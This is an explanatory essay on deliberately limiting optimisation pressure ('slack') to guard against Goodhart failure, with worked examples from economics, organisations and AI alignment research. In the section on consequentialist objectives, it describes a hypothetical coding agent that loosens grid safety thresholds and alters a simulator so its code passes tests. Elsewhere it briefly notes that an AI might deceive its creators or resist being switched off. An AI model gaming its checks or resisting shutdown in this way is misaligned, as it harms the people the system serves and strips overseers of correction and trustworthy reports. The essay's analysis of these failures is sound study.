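# Leaving slack in a system to limit the failure of proxy measures

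## What slack means when a measure stands in for a goal

Leaving slack in a system means deliberately keeping part of its behaviour or resources out of a process that otherwise maximizes some number. Writers on economics, management and artificial intelligence (AI) have recommended slack for various reasons, including protection against a common failure of proxy measures. In this failure, a school, a firm or a machine-learning system tries so hard to improve a measurable stand-in for what its designers want that the result gets worse even as the score rises.

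A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in that only partly captures the *true goal*, which is what the designer wants. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores, whether by searching through many options, training a model or paying people for results. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a simple model in which a system can be in many states. Each state *s* has a true value G(s), which the person in charge does not know and so cannot act on, and a proxy value M(s), which she does know. She picks a cut-off *c* and permits only states where M(s) is at least *c*. A higher *c* means more optimisation pressure.

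A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses what to do. A language model's policy, for instance, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given prompt. A *reference distribution* is the spread of ordinary behaviour that a designer treats as acceptably safe, such as the way experienced clerks usually settle insurance claims or the replies a language model gave before anyone trained it to score well. Ordinary behaviour may be mediocre, but people have had time to find its faults.

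### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The failure is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The best-known wording comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Some researchers respond by publishing flawed papers in journals with low standards or splitting one paper into three incomplete ones.

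Several different things can go wrong under this heading. Manheim and Garrabrant, extending a list that Garrabrant had posted in December 2017, separate four.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the true goal plus some noise, and selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary of the scheme by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it with basketball. Height helps, but the best player is 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let the true value and the noise be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_G² and σ². Among all states that score *m*, the average true value is then

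m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²).

With equal variances, a state that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. A state that scores 6 is still a better bet, so more pressure on the measure still raises the expected true value, but by less than it raises the score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's list, denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law at all, and the formula gives that view some support. Manheim and Garrabrant instead call this variant the most fundamental, since it affects every inexact measure. Whichever view is right, a designer who holds back when the noise is this well behaved gains nothing and gives up some of the true goal.

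In the *extremal* variant, a proxy that works in ordinary conditions fails because hard selection moves the system out of them. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A basketball team picked from the whole world's population by height alone would be made up of players like him. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the designer has fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line, over a range where the neglected terms were small, and selection pushes the system to where those terms are large. In other cases the relationship is right for the observed range but changes beyond it, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. In both cases the proxy fails only under strong selection, so holding back is most obviously useful against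 this variant.

*Causal* failures come from intervening. A teacher who wants better grades can simply change them, but then nobody learns anything and the grades no longer show what students know. Less crude interventions make a measure less informative gradually, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that in these cases an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example is the British authorities in colonial India, who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to collect it. (Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed".) They also include cases without a bounty, in which someone who knows what the authorities will select for acts in advance to make the selection serve his own ends. *Some Comments* argues that the scheme neglects other kinds of failure, many of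 them best understood as conflicts between a principal and the agent acting on the principal's behalf. That criticism seems fair, and it matters for organisations, where most of the pressure on a proxy passes through people who respond to it.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the importance of all four depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. If the damage grows with the pressure, slack should limit the damage by reducing the pressure. But the benefits come from pressure too, and in the regressional case with normal noise, more pressure keeps adding to them. The case for slack therefore rests on situations in which the proxy keeps rising while the true goal stalls or falls, a pattern called *Goodhart failure*.

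### Two things that people call slack

People use "slack" to mean two different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. Sometimes they mean whatever the proxy does not measure. For example, a university that promotes researchers by counting their papers does not count the hours they spend checking their data, so the promotion rule does not constrain those hours. At other times they mean whatever the designer stops the process from pushing on. If the university considers only three papers per candidate, chosen by the candidate, a fourth brings no further credit, so the pressure to produce ends at three.

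The unmeasured hours are no protection. A researcher who wants promotion can take an hour from checking, spend it on writing, and raise the count. The more her career depends on the count, the better her reasons for doing so. An omission from the measure is simply the place from which the optimiser takes what it needs. The three-paper rule works because it cancels the reward for the next paper, and an hour of checking no longer competes with that reward. (The rule has a hole of its own. Candidates will now work on whatever makes three papers look impressive, and a committee can mistake that for quality.)

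Limiting how hard a proxy measure is optimised is the only defence against its failure. In this stricter sense, *slack* is behaviour or resources that a designer deliberately keeps away from the optimiser.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists had long modelled the firm as a profit maximiser with perfect knowledge. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper on rational choice instead described a chooser with limited knowledge who *satisfices*, which means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. This oldest strand of the idea has little to do with faulty measures, because Simon was concerned with what people can compute and not with whether profit was the right thing to maximise.

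Richard Cyert and James March brought the idea into the theory of the firm in 1963. They described a large company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers, and used *organisational slack* to mean the difference between the company's total resources and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. Their examples include wages above what workers would have accepted and prices lower than the company needed to set. They held that slack exists, steadies the firm and helps it adapt, whereas in conventional theory it is zero, at least in equilibrium. However, their slack builds up as a by-product of holding the coalition together and is not designed as a safeguard.

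Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on the forum LessWrong, popularised the word among people who think about AI. His 2017 essay "Slack" defines it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, and praises it as margin for error that lets a person explore, plan ahead and turn down bad trades. *another look at slack*, a later essay that condenses a philosophy article on the subject, defends this definition by examining when a constraint binds. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike but changes nothing for the rich, who have houses. A constraint can stop binding because someone removes it, because a person has resources that cushion her against it, or because she finds a way round it. The essay also warns that removing a constraint can leave people with less slack, if it opens a competition in which they have to use up the slack they had.

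This tradition fits awkwardly with the use of slack against Goodhart failure. Mowshowitz was writing about a person's freedom. An unconstrained optimiser is completely free, but it uses all of that freedom to increase the proxy, so the designer has to add a constraint to create slack. Both uses apply in cases like a rule against working on Saturdays, which restricts work and leaves room for everything else.

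*Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short 2022 LessWrong post that its author labels half-baked, applies the idea to AI. It argues that a system with a utility function, a single numerical score for how good each state of the world is, has no slack because it pursues one thing to the exclusion of everything else. Any precisely stated goal will then suffer from Goodhart's law. The post proposes making the machine indifferent between many states of the world, so that some of the states it rates equally good may be acceptable to people and it has no incentive to trick its creators to reach a particular one.

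The replies were mixed, and one of them identified the weak point. An AI whose utility is 3 whatever happens is indifferent between all outcomes, so its behaviour depends entirely on the code that breaks ties. It has no incentive either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. A huge range of permitted outcomes includes some good ones and many bad ones, and nobody can tell which the AI will produce until somebody specifies how it chooses. Another commenter thought the post had confused slack with low impact, since people with plenty of slack can be extremely ambitious. The author answered that the impact could be high so long as the range of acceptable outcomes was broad, but this doesn't settle how the AI would choose among them.

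### Three outputs

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the objection and provides a way to compare the forms of slack. The paper is an economist's study of whether developers should build preferences into a model during training or apply them afterwards. In the example, a language model can give three replies to a certain prompt. The true value of a reply is the probability that it is acceptable to the user. The proxy is the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. This reward model has picked up an irrelevant feature that the human judges happened to favour, and its score is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times the strength of that feature.

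| | Reference probability | True value | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Output 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Output 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reference probabilities describe the model before any training on the reward. Left alone, it delivers an average true value of

0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

A policy that maximises the proxy always gives output 3, which delivers 0.4. The average proxy score rises from about 0.55 to 0.64, so anyone who watched only the score would report an improvement.

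A developer who tested this reward model beforehand would have found little to worry about, because the correlation between proxy score and true value is about 0.88 over the model's ordinary replies. The correlation would be perfect without output 3, which lowers it only slightly because it appears once in fifty replies. Output 3's proxy score is only 0.02 higher than output 1's, but a maximiser would still choose it. Of the four variants, the extremal one fits best, because the relationship between proxy and true value holds across ordinary behaviour and breaks at the very top of the scale.

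To put numbers on the objection about tie-breakers, suppose the model is wholly indifferent among the three replies. If it chooses each with equal probability, the average true value is 0.633, which is worse than leaving the model alone. If it takes whichever reply comes last in the list, the value is 0.4, the same as the maximiser's. If it draws from the reference distribution, the average is 0.743. Because the model is equally indifferent in all three cases, the result depends entirely on its default for breaking ties, which is why so many proposals for slack include a reference distribution.

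Complete indifference also discards useful information from the proxy. Outputs 1 and 2 make up 98 per cent of ordinary behaviour, and of those two, the one with the higher score is the better reply. A policy that favoured high scores without maximising them could do better than 0.743, up to 0.9 if it always gave output 1.

This example uses invented numbers to show that a proxy can look good in testing and still ruin the result under optimisation pressure. We would need evidence from real proxies to know how often this happens. But Gans also proves that if the reward equals the true value exactly, training the model towards higher reward never lowers the expected value, however weakly the developers tie the model to its old behaviour. In that case, slack prevents no loss and can only limit the improvement.

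A designer who doubts the proxy can limit optimisation in several ways. An organisation can keep a *buffer*, a reserve that its rules bar anyone from spending on the proxy, or it can attach weaker rewards to the score. A system can satisfice, accepting an option that scores well enough, or act as a *quantiliser*, picking at random from the top fraction of the reference distribution as ranked by the proxy. Developers can cap the number of options that a search examines, stop training early, or penalise a policy for moving away from the reference distribution. In the three-output case, any of these methods has to exceed 0.743 to do better than not optimising at all.

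## Why optimisation uses up whatever the measure leaves out

To see how much it costs when an optimiser takes resources from whatever the proxy leaves out, and when the cost arrives, suppose there are ten units of some resource, such as hours or money. They can go to a measured use *m*, to an unmeasured use *u*, or to nothing. The proxy is *m*. The true value is

V = √m + √u,

so both uses matter, and each further unit in either one adds less than the last.

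At the start, two units go to *m*, four go to *u* and four are idle. Someone then sets out to maximise *m*. The idle units are the easiest to take, and once they are gone, the proxy can rise further only with units from *u*.

| Stage | m (the proxy) | u | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.41 |
| Idle units used up | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.45 |
| Half of u taken | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
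| Most of u taken | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nothing left in u | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The best division is five and five, with a value of 4.47. Maximising the proxy first raises the system's value almost to that level, then lowers it below what it was before anyone intervened.

A rule that *u* must never fall below 4 keeps the value at 4.45. Nobody has to know the ideal division to write this rule, which simply freezes *u* at its starting level. The floor need not even be well placed. Under a floor *f* the optimiser ends with *f* units in *u* and the rest in *m*, and the result beats the starting value for any floor between about 0.07 and 9.93. (Square roots are forgiving here, because the first units in *u* are worth the most. If the unmeasured use paid off only in large amounts, a low floor would protect very little.)

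Enforcing the floor requires somebody to notice when *u* drops below it, so *u* cannot be wholly invisible. A cap of 6 on *m* works only if the optimiser takes the idle units first, though it looks easier to enforce because everyone can see *m*. If the extra four units come out of *u* instead, the proxy still reaches 6, but the true value is 2.45 and four units lie unused.

### Why the proxy looks good at first

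*Goodhart failures* are common in the world but surprisingly hard to produce in a simple model. As the regressional variant showed, unrelated noise in the proxy is not enough to produce them. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the old story of Soviet factories judged by the number of nails they made to look for what else the model needs.

The economic value of a factory's nails depends on their number, size and strength. Extra machines affect only the number, so a manager deciding how many machines to install can safely go by the number of nails. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, and a manager who wants a higher count will choose a smaller mould. This does not always do harm, because if a randomly chosen mould is making giant useless nails, a smaller one will produce more nails and better ones.

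According to the essay, real factories don't start from random moulds, because everyone agrees to changes that improve one indicator and harm none, so managers make them early. The factories end up at a *Pareto optimum*, where nobody can improve one indicator without harming another. From there, a higher count always means smaller or weaker nails. The net effect may still be good for a while, since a factory with a needlessly perfectionist culture may benefit from a push for more nails.

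In the ten-unit example, every state without idle units is a Pareto optimum. The perfectionist factory is like starting at *m* = 2 and *u* = 8, where the value is 4.24. Moving three units from *u* to *m* raises the value to 4.47, and each later move lowers it.

The essay gives no evidence that real systems usually start at such a point, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Cyert and March's account of the firm, in which some slack is normal. If they are right, systems more often follow the course in the table, where the early gains are real. According to a discussion under the essay, raising the measured variable also raises the true goal while there is slack, and the two conflict only at the boundary of what is feasible. Without that slack, nobody would have thought the measure a good proxy in the first place. A target's early success is therefore weak evidence that it will keep working,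 because that success may have come entirely from resources that are now gone. Economists study a related conflict in the theory of multitask incentives, where workers divide their effort between tasks that earn a bonus and tasks that don't.

### A theorem about incomplete proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L attributes. For a system that recommends content, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Raising any attribute increases human utility but also brings the state closer to the limit of what is feasible. Each attribute has a lower bound. An AI system, which they call a robot, optimises a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

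If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This argument depends on all the attributes drawing on the same limited resources.

A state with some attributes at their minimum may still be acceptable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions for serious harm:

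- For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a *compact* set, leaving the lower bounds aside. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- The lower bound of at least one missing attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes utility arbitrarily low, whichever algorithm is used. Compactness is also necessary to guarantee this result for every incomplete proxy. Compactness holds, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's cost keeps rising at or above some minimum rate, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

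In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content example, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can go below zero, a robot that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. When they ran the example, utility rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

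### When the result is worse than doing nothing

In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that its conditions describe the failure people worry about. One of his objections is that a lower bound may stop the decline early. In the ten-unit example, *u* cannot go below zero. If the system had started with *m* = 2, *u* = 1 and seven idle units, its value would have been 2.41. Maximising *m* would have raised it to 3.16, even with nothing left in *u*.

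Compactness also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, but Neth points out that the same kind of failure occurs with such functions. One can map all utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank, and a proxy maximiser still ends up in the same bad state.

He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the result about lower bounds, this condition implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. In the ten-unit example, the best state with nothing in *u* has a value of 3.16, so a system that starts at 3.41 meets the condition and one that starts at 2.41 does not.

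Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the missing features go to their minimum, the condition amounts to assuming that this would be worse than the present. It is still useful because people can sometimes judge whether it holds. A university department can ask whether any number of papers would make up for research with no significance at all, and answering requires only ranking states, not assigning them numerical utilities. However, both results concern the long run, and neither indicates how soon the decline begins.

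Neth also measures the loss from maximising *m* in the original example against two baselines. Compared with the best feasible state, the loss is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31, which is the figure a designer should consider when deciding whether to develop a better measure. The loss is only 0.25 compared with leaving the system alone, and this figure matters when the only alternative is to do nothing.

### Freezing what the proxy omits, or changing the proxy

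Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold the missing attributes constant. If the proxy equals true utility when those attributes stay at their present values, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. The floor under *u* works the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and partly unknown set of attributes alone.

Another remedy is for a human to revise the proxy at regular intervals, or to switch the robot off. On its own, this fails in the worst case, because a robot might destroy a vast amount of some missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. The only safe instruction would then be to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore relies on the same assumption as the cap on *m*, that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it gives up missing attributes only to increase the ones it pursues.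 The human then puts into the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, and replaces them as the balance shifts. As long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for these revisions to keep up, utility keeps rising until the attributes competing for a place in the proxy are equally valuable at the margin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. The proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, all others stay fixed, and the human keeps updating the choice. This leads to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the constraint convex, which roughly means that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility and takes up more resources. In the ten-unit example, at *m* = 6 and *u* = 4, one more unit of *u* is worth slightly more than one more unit of *m*, so the human would make *u* the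 target until both reach five.

Neth objects that she would need to measure *u* and know how much it contributes to the true goal. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This is a serious problem for any scheme that depends on choosing the right attributes at the right time. He also objects to freezing, because it is difficult to hold constant what nobody can measure. That objection has less force, because a rule can set aside hours or money without anyone knowing exactly how much they contribute.

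### Rare large errors

In the ten-unit example, the proxy misleads because optimisation moves resources. A proxy can also mislead because it contains errors, and the harm from selection then depends on the size of the rarest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure equal to the true goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. They select the top fraction α of options by the measure and calculate the correlation between the measure and the goal within that group. As α shrinks, the correlation may fall to zero, which makes further selection useless. They call this *weak* Goodhart. If the correlation becomes negative, further selection does harm, which they call *strong* Goodhart.

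The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. When the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation between the goal and the measure among the top scorers approaches zero extremely slowly and never becomes negative. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises at first and then levels off while the measure continues to climb. A power law is more dangerous because huge errors, though still rare, are far more likely than under a normal or exponential distribution. If the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative.

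As a simplified example, suppose the true merit of job applicants is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a test measures it perfectly, except that a fault adds 20 points to the score of one applicant in 200, chosen at random. The test looks excellent, because its scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with merit. If an employer picks at random from the top 7 per cent of scorers, the average merit is 9.3. But the top 0.5 per cent are all applicants with faulty scores, so picking only from them gives an average merit of 5, the same as ignoring the test.

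It does not fall below 5 because the fault affects good and bad applicants alike. When the goal has a limited range and the error is independent of it, extreme selection loses the benefit of the measure but does not push the result below average. For the result to be worse than that, the error must depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens. Extreme errors are most likely where the goal is worst, so the highest scores come from the worst options.

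They also offer a warning about selectivity. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

may be counter-productive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means taking roughly the top half. With 0.99 it means the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. As a general rule this is much too strict. The employer who followed it would get an average merit of about 7.5, well short of 9.3, and if the errors were normal there would be no reason to stop at all. Two proxies with the same correlation can call for very different amounts of slack, depending on errors too rare to affect the correlation much.

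Testing on a fixed set of data may not expose these errors either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to recommendation systems, whose choices change what users want. The feedback can itself produce a *heavy-tailed error*, one in which very large mistakes are rare but not vanishingly so, and it appears only after deployment. (How such errors behave under a penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour is a separate problem, which belongs with that remedy.)

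### Capable optimisers of a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable AI system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective based on outcomes. Such an objective scores what happens and ignores how the system brought it about. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross safety thresholds. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which puts the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger in this case comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

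They define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best that a policy can achieve if whoever chose it knew nothing about the environment or the true goal. In practice this is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. The *primordial value* is what a capable agent delivers when it maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these baselines, so even a moderate decline from the status quo can count.

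Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p.

Here *p* is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it grows as the primordial value approaches zero. The division by *p* makes intuitive sense because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the designer has to describe roughly 1/*p* alternatives.

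The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5 and a primordial value, adjusted for its spread, of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot to specify about human preferences, but not astronomical. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify. Their figures are illustrative and aren't based on measurements.

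The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one blackout is bad would teach the agent nothing about the next. To address this, the paper proves a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, with the same reward throughout a group and independent rewards between groups. The relevant *p* is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. The paper argues that this chance would still be tiny, assuming that environments are deterministic and that all outcomes within a group are equally attainable.

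This is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a capable agent can reach one group of outcomes almost anywhere, such as those in which it changes very little, and people value the outcomes in that group about equally. Then *p* is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to D, which may be a few bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a safe proxy that is easy to write, though it doesn't prove that one exists. Both versions also assume that what is attainable carries no information about what people want. The proof is valid under its conditions, but nobody has shown that real AI systems meet them.

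Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from a reference policy,

where λ is the optimisation pressure and the reference policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies. At λ = 0 the agent delivers the contemporary value. The theorem states that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy within that budget and some λ above zero do better. It requires only that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, and that there are finitely many policies and outcomes.

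The proof uses a proxy constructed by adding independent noise to a small multiple of the true reward. Under slight optimisation pressure, the noise averages out but the true reward does not, so the value starts to rise. This shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that any particular developer has one, and the gain might be tiny.

The calculation behind the proof is more useful when applied to an existing proxy. At λ = 0, the true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value across the reference behaviour. In the three-output example from Gans, this covariance is small but positive, so a little optimisation pressure would be better than leaving the model alone, even though full pressure does much worse. A designer whose proxy correlates positively with the goal in ordinary behaviour therefore has a good reason to optimise somewhat, but she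 can't tell from the initial rate where to stop.

### Finding the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation should stop. They use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies the objective its developers specified. In practice it never quite does, because the model cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training ends before it finds the best settings. Developers also cannot fully express what they want in a formal objective. Some gap between what they intend and how the model behaves is therefore inevitable.

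They argue that because nobody has described this gap mathematically, nobody can distinguish it from the kind that leads to disaster under strong optimisation. They add that capable AI agents may resist correction, which could make the damage irreversible, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

The ten-unit example supports the claim about the breaking point, at least for an observer who sees only the proxy. As *m* climbs from 2 to 10, that observer's record shows no change at 6, where the decline begins. Testing may not help much either, since an employer who checked the faulty test on 100 applicants would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no faulty score.

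The rest of the argument is less secure. The gap between proxy and goal can be of the mild kind, as when errors are normally distributed. Maier and colleagues treat the severe kind as the plausible default largely because the conditions for a mild outcome are narrow and nobody has shown that they hold. They also count ending training early as a source of error, but developers often do this on purpose and it limits optimisation, so it belongs with the remedy. A harder problem is that their central claim counts against any specific limit. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be confident that a limit is on the safe side of it, or that it doesn't needlessly sacrifice most of the benefit.

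Neth also considers "chill optimization", a strategy that needs less foresight. The designer builds the best proxy she can, optimises it until the true value starts to fall, and then stops and looks for a better proxy. She needs to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, not its size. In the ten-unit example she would stop just after *m* = 6, with a value of about 4.45, which is as good as the result with the floor.

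Neth acknowledges that the effects of optimisation may arrive late, that the true value may fall for unrelated reasons, and that an AI system may not let itself be switched off. The table shows another difficulty. After *m* = 6, taking the next three units from *u* lowers the true value by a total of 0.45, whereas taking the last unit lowers it by 0.84. An overseer who notices only a fall of 10 per cent or more would let the process run until about *m* = 9, when losing one more unit would leave the system worse off than when it started.

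## Reserves and weaker incentives in organisations

Organisations limit the pressure on their measures mainly by holding back some staff, money or time as a buffer, or by tying pay less closely to scores. Both practices are much older than AI, so there is some evidence of what organisations give up by using them.

### Spare capacity and waiting times

Many hospitals, call centres and repair shops judge their managers by utilisation, the share of working time in which staff are busy. By that measure, spare capacity is waste. But the measure leaves out waiting time, which in the simplest queueing models rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

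Suppose one doctor sees patients in the order they arrive. Patients turn up at random, and the length of a consultation is random too. (In the standard model, both the gaps between arrivals and the consultations follow exponential distributions.) If the doctor is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a patient who walks in finds ρ/(1 − ρ) people ahead of her on average, counting anyone already in the consulting room. Each of them takes one average consultation to deal with, so her mean wait, measured in consultations, is also

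ρ / (1 − ρ).

| Utilisation | Mean wait, in consultations | Mean wait if a consultation averages 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 90 to 95 per cent lets the doctor see about 6 per cent more patients but more than doubles their wait. At 100 per cent the queue grows without limit. A manager who starts at 50 per cent can raise her score a good deal before anyone complains, but by the time the waits are intolerable, each further point of utilisation lengthens them far more than the early points did.

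A system needs more spare capacity when its work is more irregular. If every consultation took the same time, the waits in the table would be half as long, and spacing out arrivals with appointments would shorten them further. An assembly line may therefore run well at a level of utilisation that would cause very long waits in an emergency department.

This kind of reserve protects against chance, and it would be needed even with a good measure. If the manager's score gave waiting times their proper weight, she would leave the doctor idle for part of the day without any rule telling her to. The floor in the ten-unit example, by contrast, helped only because the proxy ignored one of the two uses. The two kinds of reserve also need different rules. Staff must be able to use a reserve against shocks when a shock comes, but people chasing a bad measure must not be able to use the reserve that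 protects against it, even in a month when their figures look poor.

### Reserves that nobody may use

In 2008, Charles Goodhart told a parable about a rule that makes a reserve unusable. A traveller arrives at a railway station late at night and finds a taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him because a local by-law requires one taxi to be waiting at the station at all times.

Whoever wrote the by-law presumably wanted late travellers to get home. An inspector who counted taxis would find perfect compliance, so the count has become a bad proxy for that aim. A reserve that nobody may ever use protects nothing, so it is not slack. A workable by-law has to specify when the last taxi may leave and how soon another must replace it.

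Goodhart wrote about the liquid assets that regulators make banks hold, but the problem also arises with bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank that falls below its minimum capital requirement may lose its licence, so the minimum is like the taxi that cannot leave. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added buffers above the minimum that banks may draw on in bad times, though doing so limits the dividends and bonuses they can pay.

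The Covid-19 pandemic was the first serious test of these buffers. In the spring of 2020, regulators in many countries urged banks to use them and keep lending, but few banks did. Cyril Couaillier and other economists at the European Central Bank examined loan records and found that banks with little headroom above their buffers reduced lending relative to other banks. Some firms that depended on the constrained banks then cut jobs. The test was incomplete because government support for borrowers kept losses low and few banks had to choose between using a buffer and failing. But using the buffer was expensive even with regulators' permission, and the difference in lending suggests that banks treated it as part of the minimum.

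### Slack and innovation

Too much slack can also reduce innovation. In a 1996 study of two multinational companies, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked managers how badly their department's output would suffer if it lost 10 per cent of its staff's time or of its budget. The less the output would suffer, the more slack the department had. Innovation followed an inverted U, highest in departments with moderate slack and lower at both extremes. Nohria and Gulati argue that this is because slack lets people try things with uncertain results but also weakens the discipline that ends bad projects.

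The finding is plausible but hard to apply. It rests on managers' own estimates, and a comparison between departments cannot establish that slack caused the difference, since successful departments may attract more resources. The study also gives no figure that another firm could adopt. It provides little evidence about Goodhart failure, because it did not compare departments under strong and weak pressure to meet a target. Later research has found that slack tends to go with better financial performance, but cause and effect are again unclear because profitable firms can afford more slack.

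### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

An employer can keep money or working hours in reserve, but not part of a worker's attention. She can, though, reduce the reward for directing that attention at the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this may be the best she can do, even when the worker responds strongly to money and the measure is accurate.

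One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a home. He can spend his time on finishing promptly, which is easy to measure, or on courtesy and attention to detail, which are not. Both kinds of work are equally tiring per hour. He doesn't mind working up to some limit, and needs extra pay only beyond it. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part.

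Under these assumptions, the best contract that is linear in measured performance pays a fixed wage. If the contractor gets any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on detail takes as much effort as an hour spent on speed but earns him less. He therefore spends no time on detail, and the job is worthless. A penalty for speed would make him neglect speed instead and work less overall. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to prefer either task, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks.

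Suppose a worker will happily work ten hours, and the value of the job is the square root of the product of the hours he spends on speed and the hours he spends on detail. On a fixed wage, he spends five hours on each, for a value of 5. If a bonus for speed persuades him to work 14 hours, he spends all 14 on speed and the value is zero.

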